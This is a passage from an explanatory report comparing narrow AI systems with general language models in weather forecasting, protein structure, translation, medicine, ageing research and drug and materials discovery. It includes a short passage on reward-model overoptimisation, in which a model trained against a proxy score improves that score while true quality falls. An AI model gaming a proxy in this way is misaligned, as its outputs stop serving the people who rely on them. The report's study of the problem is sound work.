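| ECMWF forecast for comparison | HRES, a single detailed forecast | ENS, an ensemble of 50 |
| Combinations of variable, height and lead time | 1,380 | 1,320 |
| Share on which the AI system was significantly better | 90% | 97.4% |

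Most of the cases where GraphCast did worse than the physical model were in the stratosphere, which had little weight in its training. Neither system had special training on cyclones, yet both forecast cyclone tracks better than the physical model did.

The researchers scored each AI system against ERA5 and each ECMWF forecast against the centre's own maps. This is fair in that each forecast is compared with the kind of map it started from, but the targets differ slightly between the two groups. Later work on cyclones avoids this problem by using the storms' observed positions.

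### AI forecasts in daily use

ECMWF now runs its own AI system, AIFS, every day. A single-forecast version started in February 2025 and an ensemble followed that July, when ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on measures such as surface temperature. The centre's article *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports gains of up to 25%, but also shows worse results high in the atmosphere. A second version went live on 12 May 2026, with ocean wave forecasts and more levels in the stratosphere. On the same day, ECMWF upgraded its physical model, which still runs alongside AIFS (ECMWF, 2026).

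The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025, including one from Google DeepMind. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports an analysis of that year's Atlantic season by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre. Over the season, DeepMind's ensemble predicted storms' tracks and strength better than every other computer model, though not for every storm. About three days before Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica at Category 5, the highest level, the ensemble also gave forecasters unusual confidence that the storm would intensify rapidly.

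By 2026 the centre's specialists relied on blends of forecasts that included the model. The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) cites a DeepMind paper from August which found that the model gives forecasters about an extra day, making a three-day forecast as good as a two-day one used to be. In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. According to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there.

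Dan Brown of the hurricane centre told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that specialists still have to judge which models to trust because individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Several meteorologists are also uneasy that they can't see why an AI forecast is right or wrong. One accurately forecast storm is weak evidence, and Franklin's analysis of a whole season is more convincing.

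### Storms stronger than any in the archive

A physical simulator applies the same equations to a record-breaking storm as to an ordinary one, but a system that learned from past weather might have no basis for predicting a storm stronger than any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing the strongest storms from a model's training data.

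They used FourCastNet, an AI model that also learns from ERA5. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers deleted every map on which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, roughly those with a cyclone of Category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the data, so they also trained a control version with a random quarter removed. For other versions, they removed the strong storms of only one ocean region. They trained each version five times and tested it on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

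| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong cyclones kept | about as good |
| Strong cyclones removed everywhere | intensification stalled, with pressure barely falling below 980 |
| Strong cyclones removed from one ocean region | storms there did intensify, but usually less than with all the data |

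When a forecast started from a storm that was already very strong, the version trained without strong cyclones predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, a forecaster relying on this version would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm. The forecaster could not have spotted the problem from the model's ordinary scores, because it forecast everyday weather and cyclone tracks as well as the full version did.

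The training data still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure. These didn't help, probably because they draw their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing water. Strong tropical cyclones in another ocean did help, so FourCastNet could transfer what it had learned between places as long as it had seen the same kind of storm.

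Sun and colleagues expect the same failure in other AI weather models, since these learn in similar ways. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that physical models were also better at forecasting record-breaking weather. But *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that the ranking depends heavily on the scoring. Zhang and colleagues looked only at occasions when a record did fall, so false alarms on other days didn't count. This favours HRES, which forecasts records much more often. AI models trained to predict an average rarely forecast a record, and they usually score better when false alarms are penalised more heavily.

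Ensembles avoid this problem because some of their scenarios can be extreme. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* that AI ensembles beat ECMWF's ensemble on record heat in every region and at every lead time they examined. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports a similar advantage across most of the weather variables it covers.

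These results are compatible with the FourCastNet experiment. A temperature that breaks the record in one town may be ordinary a few hundred kilometres away, so a model's training data may have included plenty of similar weather. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, removed every comparable storm on Earth from the training data. A fair test of the newer ensembles would retrain one of them with the same kind of removal.

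Cyclone strength is still a weak point. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested FGN, the Google DeepMind model that followed GenCast. FGN located about 90% of the 41 scorable storms from 2025 more accurately than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. But it underestimated the peak winds, while the average of ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. ERA5 also makes cyclones too weak, and FGN's storms resembled those in ERA5 even after further training on more detailed maps. FGN may have learned this error from ERA5, although Chalumeau and colleagues don't claim to have shown this. Their test covered only storms that formed, so it doesn't measure how often a model predicts a cyclone that never appears.

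### Closed tasks, with almost no text in them

Predicting protein structure and predicting weather are both close to being closed tasks, where the input contains everything needed to work out the answer. A protein's sequence and related sequences in databases are usually enough to work out its shape. AlphaFold 2 does worse when the shape depends on a partner molecule that isn't in the input. AlphaFold 3 partly fixes this by taking partner molecules as input too.

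A map of today's weather also contains nearly all the case-specific information a forecaster could use, but the measurements are imperfect and small errors grow. Majumdar's ratio, the share of the uncertainty that the input removes, therefore falls as the forecast gets longer. No amount of general knowledge would raise it, so reading Florida's newspapers would not help someone predict where a hurricane will be in a few days.

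The data are also dense and numerical. Every ERA5 map uses the same grid, and every structure in the Protein Data Bank is a list of atoms with coordinates. Very little of this information exists as prose, so training on text helps a general model much less here than it did in mathematics, where the training text included the literature.

This makes it plausible that narrow systems would beat general models here, but the results above don't test it, because they only compare narrow systems with each other. AlphaFold 2 beat other protein software, and GraphCast and GenCast beat a physical simulator. Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold as their main example of why specialists win, but no general model competed with it at CASP14.

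The size of a weather forecast is by itself a serious obstacle for a language model. A ten-day GraphCast forecast contains about 9.4 billion numbers. If a language model needed three tokens for each number, it would have to write about 28 billion tokens, more than a fifth of what OpenAI's 10,000 agents wrote in the Navier–Stokes effort. GraphCast produces the forecast in under a minute on one chip. A general model could attempt a different, smaller task, such as predicting tomorrow's temperature in one city.

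Proteins don't raise this difficulty, because a chain of 384 residues has around 3,000 atoms, not counting hydrogen, and a language model could write out all their coordinates in a few minutes. The hard part is getting the coordinates right to within an atom's width, and it is an open question whether a general model could learn to do that from the same archive. Developers have little reason to find out, because AlphaFold 2's code and GraphCast's trained network are public, and a general model can run them as it can run Stockfish.

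## Common sense, translation, medicine and finance: where general models overtook narrow ones

No general model competed with AlphaFold or GraphCast, but many language tasks allow direct comparisons between narrow and general systems. Researchers spent years building dedicated systems for common-sense puzzles, translation, medical questions and financial documents. General models have since overtaken most of them, often without training specific to the task. The main exceptions are in molecular biology, where the input is a list of measurements instead of text.

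### A pronoun that needs common sense

In a Winograd schema, changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed a test made of such sentences in 2012, and their best-known example is this:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too *big*.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too *small*.

In the Winograd schema "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. The grammar is identical, so a solver needs to know that a container has to be larger than whatever goes inside it. Checking an answer is easy, since there are only two candidates and an answer key. But experts had written only a few hundred schemas by hand, which left little training data for dedicated solvers. AlphaProof would have had the same problem in mathematics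 without the millions of statements translated into formal language for its training.

A 2016 contest offered $25,000 to any program that scored 90%. The first round had 60 problems that asked what a pronoun referred to. According to the organisers' report in *AI Magazine*, the best program got 58% right, while random guessing would have got about 45%, and no program qualified for the second round.

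Progress came from models trained to predict text. In 2018 Trinh and Le, two Google researchers, replaced the pronoun with each candidate and used language models to calculate which sentence was more probable. This solved 64% of a standard set of 273 schemas. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached 71% in 2019, and GPT-3 reached 88% in 2020 without being given any worked examples.

The first system to reach 90%, in 2019, was narrow by the definition used here. Sakaguchi and colleagues took RoBERTa, a network trained on general text, and trained it further on WinoGrande, their collection of about 40,000 new pronoun problems. It then scored 90.1% on the original set, but it could only choose between candidate answers. Broad training was therefore important even though the final system was narrow.

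GPT-3 could have memorized some of the answers. OpenAI found 132 of the schemas in the model's training text, though in a different format. GPT-3 scored only 2.6% lower on schemas without such overlaps, so memorization probably explains little of the result.

### What a model learns by predicting the next word

General models learned most of what they know from a check that takes almost no computation. During training, a language model reads a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Training then reveals the real next word and reduces the penalty

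−log *P*(next word)

where *P* is the probability that the model gave to that word. Suppose the text so far is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too" and the next word is "big". A model that gave "big" a probability of 10% gets a penalty of 2.30. If it had given 50%, the penalty would have been 0.69. (Real models predict tokens rather than whole words.)

Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, each a small test with a known answer. That is thousands of times the number of games from which AlphaZero learned chess. The written record is a measurement archive, in the sense used for proteins and weather, and it covers nearly every subject that people write about.

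Learning to predict text gives a model practice at many tasks that nobody chose in advance. Doing a calculation helps the model predict the last line of the worked solution. A page with the same paragraph in French and English gives practice in translation, and a case report that describes symptoms before naming the disease gives practice in diagnosis.

Both general and narrow models learned from checks that were easy to run, so easy checking doesn't separate them. But general models were checked on predicting the next word in a document, which is a different task from the ones people later gave them. A diagnosis can be a very likely continuation of a document and still be wrong, and where many documents repeat the same mistake, training rewards the model for repeating it. Next-word prediction is therefore a proxy check for almost everything people want from a general model, which is why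 developers added further stages of training.

### Translation

Translation was one of the first successes of narrow neural networks, and it has an unusually good public test. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly competition on new texts and pays people to judge the translations.

*The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*, the report on a 2024 translation competition, found that Anthropic's general model Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the winners in 9 of 11 language pairs under human evaluation. Automatic scoring had favoured Tower, a specialist model from the translation company Unbabel. Tencent reported that its specialised translation model, Hunyuan-MT, came first in 30 of 31 language pairs under automatic scoring in the 2025 competition, but in the human evaluation Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the leading group for most pairs.

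The automatic scores are proxies for human judgment. A typical one comes from a neural network trained to imitate human ratings. Unbabel used such scores to choose between candidate translations and Tencent used them in training, so both systems could have been tuned to the scores as well as to what readers like.

Both specialists were language models with broad training before their developers focused on translation. A small specialist of this kind can still be a good choice where price matters. We can't conclude from the competition that broad knowledge alone produced the general models' lead, because Claude and Gemini are probably much larger than Hunyuan-MT, which has 7 billion parameters.

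### Medicine and finance

The early comparison in medicine used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In 2023 Google trained its general model PaLM 2 further on medical questions, and the resulting model, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5%. GPT-4, given only five worked examples, scored 81.4%.

Nori and colleagues at Microsoft then raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without retraining it. Their method, Medprompt, has three parts:

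1. For each question, it finds similar questions in a training set and includes them in the prompt.
2. It adds explanations of those answers that GPT-4 wrote itself.
3. It asks the question several times with the options in a different order and takes the most common answer.

None of these steps needs a doctor, though the first needs exam questions with known answers. The 9-point gain is larger than the earlier gap between the two models. Nobody applied the full method to Med-PaLM 2, which used a different way of combining several answers, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4 knew more medicine.

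More recent comparisons use products that doctors can buy. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025) compared two clinical assistants, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 1,000 test items came from MedQA and HealthBench, a set of health conversations. The general models did better, and GPT-5 did best. OpenAI made both GPT-5 and HealthBench, which may have helped GPT-5 but doesn't explain why Google's and Anthropic's models also beat the clinical tools.

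In finance, Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model, on data that was about half financial text. Later in 2023, Li, Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on some of the same tasks. On ConvFinQA, which asks a series of questions about figures in company reports, GPT-4 got about 76% right and BloombergGPT 43%. GPT-4 is a newer model with far better reasoning, and these questions mostly require finding the right numbers and doing arithmetic with them. A dedicated system still did better than GPT-4 at identifying the names of people and companies in financial documents, a task with a fixed format and little need for outside knowledge.

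Specialised training can still help where answers are easy to check. Fin-R1, a financial model with 7 billion parameters, appeared in 2025. Its developers trained it using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method that improved language models at mathematics. They reported that it scored close to DeepSeek-R1, a general model nearly a hundred times as large, and beat it on the ConvFinQA benchmark. The developers ran these tests themselves, and DeepSeek-R1 was no longer the strongest general model by the end of 2025.

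### Grading answers that have no key

Unlike a multiple-choice exam, a patient's question has no answer key. There are two common ways to score the quality of open-ended answers for training.

The older one learns from comparisons. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score *r*, so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B is

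1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

If A scores 2 points more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. Training then adjusts the language model to write answers with high scores. This worked very well for following instructions. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

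The newer way uses a *rubric*, a marking scheme for one question. For a message about sudden chest pain, a doctor might assign 10 points for advice to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about other symptoms, and −8 for suggesting that the patient wait until morning. Another language model checks which criteria the answer meets. An answer that only advises calling an ambulance scores 10 of 13 possible points, or 0.77. Training can use this score in place of the 1 or 0 that a mathematics answer gets.

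OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations with 48,562 rubric criteria written by 262 physicians. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by researchers at Scale AI, found that training against rubrics improved HealthBench scores by up to about 30% relative to training in which a model rated each answer as a whole. This is good evidence that the training helps models meet more criteria. But the final scores also came from a language model applying a rubric, so they don't measure whether patients would be better off.

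Training too hard against such a score can make answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested this in 2022, using a large reward model in place of human judgement and smaller ones trained to imitate it. When they trained a language model against a small reward model, the large model's rating of its answers rose at first and then fell, while the small model's rating kept rising.

A more basic difficulty with using a language model as the judge is that it may not know enough to judge. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured the benefit of a check by its *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and 75% of the answers the judge accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points.

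The gains were larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for common-sense questions, science questions and general knowledge. Someone who couldn't solve a Sudoku can still check whether every row of a completed grid is right, but confirming that a drug is the right treatment takes roughly the same knowledge as choosing it. Models acting as judges also tended to accept wrong answers that resembled their own, so a model from a different family was usually a better judge than the model that wrote the answer.

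Lu and colleagues used judges that had no reference material, and their largest model had 72 billion parameters, so stronger judges may do better. But their result helps explain why rubrics are useful. The doctor who writes a rubric supplies the medical knowledge, and the judge only has to check whether an answer contains it. Checking takes little work because experts did the hard part in advance, as with the answer keys that Wei describes. The experts' work covers only the questions they wrote rubrics for, and the hope is that the model will apply what it learned to other questions.

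Rubrics can also guide a model while it writes, without any training. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) combines the predictions of a model that has seen the rubric with those of the same model without it, mainly for the first part of an answer. This improved results on difficult HealthBench questions by up to 26.5%. A model can therefore give better answers when it knows what the experts want, but a new patient's question doesn't come with a rubric.

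The same paper includes a method that needs no outside judge. It generates many answers and picks one where the model was relatively certain of its words towards the end. For engineering drawings, this beat a single attempt by 20%. A model's confidence is therefore somewhat informative about quality, but this method does little to catch errors that the model makes confidently every time.

### Small models and measurements of ageing

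LongevityBench is the best counter-example to the general models' success. It contains 17 tasks about ageing, based on clinical records, genes and several kinds of molecular measurement, including DNA methylation (a pattern of chemical tags on DNA that changes with age) and proteomics (the levels of many proteins in a sample). In a typical task, a model uses such measurements to estimate a person's age or to decide which of two people is older.

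The drug company Insilico Medicine developed the benchmark and also built the models that did best on it. It took five small language models, with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, and trained them further on data about ageing. The paper appeared in *Cell* in September. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports in its announcement of the paper that its 9-billion-parameter model had the highest overall score of 26 systems, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even the smallest model beat most of the frontier systems, though the announcement gives their number as 18 in one place and 16 in another.

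The advantage was clearest on some of the molecular tasks. Alex Zhavoronkov, the company's founder, told Arab News that a specialised model beat the best frontier system at comparing ages from methylation data. The 0.6-billion-parameter model also estimated age much more accurately than the best general model on a proteomic task.

This result is not surprising, because little of this information exists as ordinary text, as with protein structure and weather. The small models had trained on similar measurements, and the frontier models had not. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of specialised data than for the value of small models, and it doesn't show how a frontier model would do after the same training.

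Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, tested one of the specialised models separately, on three of the multiple-choice tasks. These ask for a person's age band, which of two people is older, and whether somebody survived for ten years. They compared it with Qwen3-14B, a general model about eight times its size, and with a rule that always gives the same answer:

| System | Share of answers right |
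|---|---|
| Specialised model, 1.7 billion parameters | 63% |
| Always the same answer | 54% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning switched off | 20% |
| Qwen3-14B, with the better of two automatically improved prompts | 54% |

The 20% score understates Qwen3-14B's ability, because the scoring program couldn't read 44% of its responses and marked them wrong. Of the responses it could read, about 36% were right. The improved prompts fixed the format, but on the survival question the model then answered "Yes" at least 94% of the time, much like the fixed rule, and did not do noticeably better than that rule.

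The specialised model seems to have learned something that the larger one lacks, but it is only 9 points better than a rule that ignores the patient. Xu and Chen didn't test any frontier models, so Insilico's most important comparison still depends on its own benchmark.

General models do better when the evidence about a person's health comes in words. *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age*, a review, describes how Li and colleagues gave a language model the reports of routine health examinations and asked it to estimate each person's age. In 75.7% of comparable pairs, the model had given the higher estimate to the person who died sooner. Its estimates predicted mortality better than methylation scores, conventional machine-learning models or a standard frailty index. A research proposal published by UK Biobank, which holds the data, identifies the model as Llama3-70B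 and notes that nobody had yet tested the method on people entirely outside the original study.

This comparison shows how much the form of the input matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of model, because an examination report may contain more information about a person's risk of dying than a methylation pattern does. The review also warns against treating the estimates as an explanation of ageing, because they summarise a person's recorded health.

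The specialised models also compete with older, narrower tools called *ageing clocks*, which are formulas that estimate age from one kind of measurement, such as methylation. *The End of Aging Clocks* describes an earlier version of Insilico's approach, in which a specialised form of Qwen3-14B estimated age from methylation with an average error of 4.34 years, better than the well-known Horvath clock. With suitable training, a language model can beat a narrow formula at reading molecular data and also perform several other tasks related to ageing.

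General models also win at some molecular tasks. *AssayBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict which genes will matter in a laboratory screen from a description of the experiment. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 beat language models and agents built for biology, as well as a neural network trained for this task. About 22 of Gemini's top 100 genes were real hits, so the predictions are useful for choosing what to test but can't replace the experiment. The language models' scores fell by more than the trained network's on the newest screens, probably because their training data included papers about some of the older experiments or closely related ones.

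## New drugs and materials: quick predictions and slow tests

Predicting which genes will matter in a laboratory screen, as in AssayBench, helps early in the search for a drug, when tests are still fairly quick. A computer can predict within minutes whether a molecule fits a protein, and a laboratory can measure the fit soon afterwards. A narrow system can train on these quick tests, but finding out whether the molecule helps patients takes years and costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

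### From a computed fit to a clinical trial

Most drugs work by attaching to a *target*, usually a protein involved in the disease, and changing what it does. A candidate goes through roughly these tests:

1. A program predicts whether the molecule will attach to the target, and how tightly.
2. Chemists make the molecule and measure its effect on the target in a laboratory test, or *assay*, first on the protein and then on living cells.
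3. Animals receive it, which shows whether it is poisonous and whether it relieves something like the human disease.
4. In phase I, a few dozen people take it, usually healthy volunteers. Doctors check its safety and how the body absorbs and removes it.
5. In phase II, patients take it, and doctors look for the first real evidence that it works.
6. In phase III, a larger and longer trial compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment. Regulators then decide whether to approve it.

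In 2010 Paul and colleagues, mostly at the drug company Eli Lilly, published widely used estimates for each stage. The predictions and assays in the list above fall within the first three rows of the table. The dollar figures date from about 2008, so today's costs are higher.

| Stage | Years | Cost of one attempt | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding molecules that act on the target | 1 | $1 million | 20% |
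| Selecting the promising ones | 1.5 | $2.5 million | 25% |
| Refining them into one candidate | 2 | $10 million | 15% |
| Animal and other safety tests | 1 | $5 million | 31% |
| Phase I | 1.5 | $15 million | 46% |
| Phase II | 2.5 | $40 million | 66% |
| Phase III | 2.5 | $150 million | 30% |
| Regulatory review | 1.5 | $40 million | 9% |

The early failure rates look low because they count whole projects, each of which may go through thousands of molecules. Multiplying the success rates gives one approved drug for every 24 projects, or every 9 drugs that enter phase I. Cancer drugs fail more often. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that fewer than 5% pass all three phases, which take 10.8 years and cost $671 million on average, including failed programmes and the cost of capital.

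### What a screen can and can't tell

Predicting binding by computer is a proxy check on whether a molecule will become a medicine. If 1 compound in 10,000 works, and a computer screen passes every working compound but also 1% of the rest, about 100 useless compounds pass for every working one, as with the error-prone check in the cost model. So only about 1% of the compounds that pass will work, even though the screen classifies 99% of compounds correctly.

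In general, if a share *b* of compounds works and the screen wrongly passes a share *f* of the others, the share of passing compounds that work is

*b* / (*b* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The screen is still very useful, because a laboratory now has to test about 101 compounds to find one that works, where it would otherwise need 10,000. Lowering *f* brings the number down further:

| Useless compounds that pass | Passing compounds that work | Laboratory tests per working compound |
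|---|---|---|
| all (no screen) | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 101 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 11 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 2 |

Running the same program again doesn't raise the percentage of passing compounds that work, because the same useless ones pass. Adding a different test helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Screening a thousand times as many compounds doesn't raise the percentage, because a thousand times as many useless ones pass too. If a company tests only the highest scorers, it may be choosing the compounds on which the program is most wrong.

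Better predictions of binding also can't correct a wrong choice of target. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that blocking a company's chosen target would treat the disease. Even if a perfect screen found a molecule that blocked the target, the drug would still have a two-in-three chance of failing. Designing another million molecules for the same target wouldn't change those odds, because they all depend on the same guess about the disease. In Go, by contrast, AlphaZero trained directly on the result that mattered, which was winning the game.

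### Where the savings would come from

Estimates by Paul and colleagues give a sense of what better predictions could save. They estimate that each approved drug costs about $870 million, including failures but not the cost of capital. Clinical trials account for nearly two-thirds of this. ProMarket gives a higher total of roughly $2.6 billion and also attributes most of it to trials and the failures within them.

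If everything before phase I became free and instantaneous, a company would save about a third of the $870 million and five and a half of the 13.5 years, but trials and review would still take eight years. Raising the success rate in phase II from 34% to 50% would save a little over a fifth of the money, because the company would need fewer candidates at every earlier stage.

### How AI-derived drugs have done in trials

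The best-known count of results comes from Jayatunga and colleagues, who in 2024 examined the pipelines of more than 100 biotechnology companies founded around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, their definition was broad and included vaccines, old drugs that AI had matched to new diseases, and drugs for which AI had found only the target.

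| | Successes | Rate | Approximate 95% range | Historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68–97% | 40–65% |
| Phase II | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% | about 40% |

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains the pattern by what each phase tests. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, so a high success rate suggests that AI is good at designing molecules the body tolerates. Phase II tests whether acting on the drug's target treats the disease, and AI has shown no clear advantage there. The one-in-three example fits this explanation, but ten drugs are far too few to establish it. The phase II range is wide enough to include both a serious failure of AI and a large improvement.

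The choice of targets and chemistry could also explain the phase I result. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who point out that most AI programmes have worked on well-understood targets with familiar chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. Nobody has compared AI-derived drugs with conventional drugs for the same targets.

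If the phase I advantage is real, it matters more than the phase II figure alone suggests. With success rates of 88% in phase I and 40% in phase II, about 35% of drugs would get through both phases, compared with 18% at the rates in the table by Paul and colleagues. ProMarket's conclusion that AI has made almost no difference to trials and their failures would then seem too strong, though it seems about right if Bender's reading is correct.

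Some of the failures are well documented. Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of clinical setbacks. Exscientia stopped developing a cancer drug after a competitor's data suggested that the approach wasn't very effective. DSP-1181 had a good safety record in phase I but went no further, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. Companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons, so a discontinued drug doesn't always mean the prediction was bad. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026).

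### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, one of the most advanced of these drugs, is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within three to four years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. This report counts the AI tools as narrow because they were built for drug discovery.

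*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the design step. The system started from the structure of one region of TNIK and generated molecules that could form a hydrogen bond with a particular part of that region. The designers added a water-repelling group to fill a deep pocket in the protein. In *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, Ren, Aliper and colleagues report that it took about 18 months to get from discovering the target to a candidate. The first three stages in the table take four and a half years.

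Results from the phase IIa trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo (17 patients) or one of three doses (18 each) for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the most air a person can breathe out after a deep breath.

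Patients on the highest dose, 60 milligrams once a day, gained 98.4 millilitres on average, with a 95% range of 10.9 to 185.9. Patients on the placebo lost 20.3 millilitres on average, with a range from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6. The groups differed by about 119 millilitres. A rough calculation from the published ranges gives a 95% range for that difference from slightly below zero to almost 250, so it could be due to chance. This was also the best result among three doses, which makes a chance finding more likely.

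The safety results were mixed. Seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of 17 on the placebo, although the researchers judged that serious events caused by the treatment were rare and about equally common in each group. *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) reports that seven patients stopped treatment because of liver problems. Four of them were also taking nintedanib, an existing drug for the disease. Only 12 of the 18 patients on the highest dose completed the course. The researchers list as limitations the small groups, the short follow-up and the fact that all the patients lived in China.

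In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase III trial. The trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks, which addresses two of those limitations, but all 47 centres are again in China. The main measure is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity, a proxy for how long and how well patients live. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects final approval to take three to four years if all goes well, at least twice as long as the AI-assisted search for the molecule took.

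### Isomorphic Labs

Isomorphic Labs has more money than its competitors but less clinical evidence. Hassabis founded the company in 2021, as a spin-off from Google DeepMind, to develop drugs using AlphaFold's successors. Its design system, IsoDDE, predicts how a molecule sits in a protein and how tightly it binds. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) describes the prediction of binding strength as a sharper filter for choosing which molecules merit costly laboratory tests. A sharper filter would lower *f* in the worked example.

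The company says that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of Runs N' Poses, the benchmark on which earlier models did badly with unfamiliar molecules. It also says that IsoDDE predicts binding strength better than physics-based methods. If these claims are correct, they partly rebut the criticism that such models mostly memorise. But The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* notes that nobody has independently replicated the results.

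The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that Isomorphic Labs has 17 candidate molecules in development. According to The Pharma Letter's profile, written before the latest funding round, no human had yet received any of them, and the company hoped to begin human trials by the end of 2026. On 17 November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised another $5 billion, had "positive preclinical results" and was moving its first programmes towards clinical trials. So even the company with the strongest record in structure prediction can't yet say whether its predictions lead to drugs that work.

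### Two million crystals

New materials don't need clinical trials, but as with drugs, passing the quick check is far from proof that a material is useful. In November 2023, a Google DeepMind team published a paper in *Nature* on GNoME, a narrow system that predicts which crystals are stable. A crystal is stable in this sense if no mixture of other known compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy. An unstable crystal tends to turn into a lower-energy mixture.

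GNoME generated candidate materials, for example by swapping elements in known crystals, and used a neural network to estimate their energy. A slower program then calculated the energy of the promising ones using density functional theory, an approximation to quantum mechanics. GNoME trained the network on those results and repeated the process. When the network was given the full crystal structure, the share of its picks that the slower program confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80% in six rounds. We would expect such a gain when a narrow system can train on a simulator's results.

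The team reported 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with those already known. About 381,000 remained stable when the team also compared the new crystals with one another. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of them.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reviewed the list in *Chemistry of Materials* in 2024. They called the approach promising but found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Thousands of entries contain rare radioactive elements, which few applications could use, and many others are slight variations on known compounds. Cheetham and Seshadri also argued that a compound shouldn't be called a material until someone shows that it does something useful. Google DeepMind told the news site 404 Media that it stood by its claims and pointed to the hundreds of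 predicted crystals that other scientists had made.

Both sides can be right, because they describe different checks. The 736 crystals are good evidence that GNoME can predict stability, but they provide little evidence about usefulness, which GNoME never scored.

Even after a crystal is made, the test that identifies it can be unreliable. Also in November 2023, A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the patterns in 2024 and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They argued that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, A-Lab had probably made a known compound in which some atoms are mixed at random, and the software had mistaken it for a new one with the atoms in a regular order. Expert crystallographers caught the error because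 they knew that such mixing is common.

### Choosing what to test

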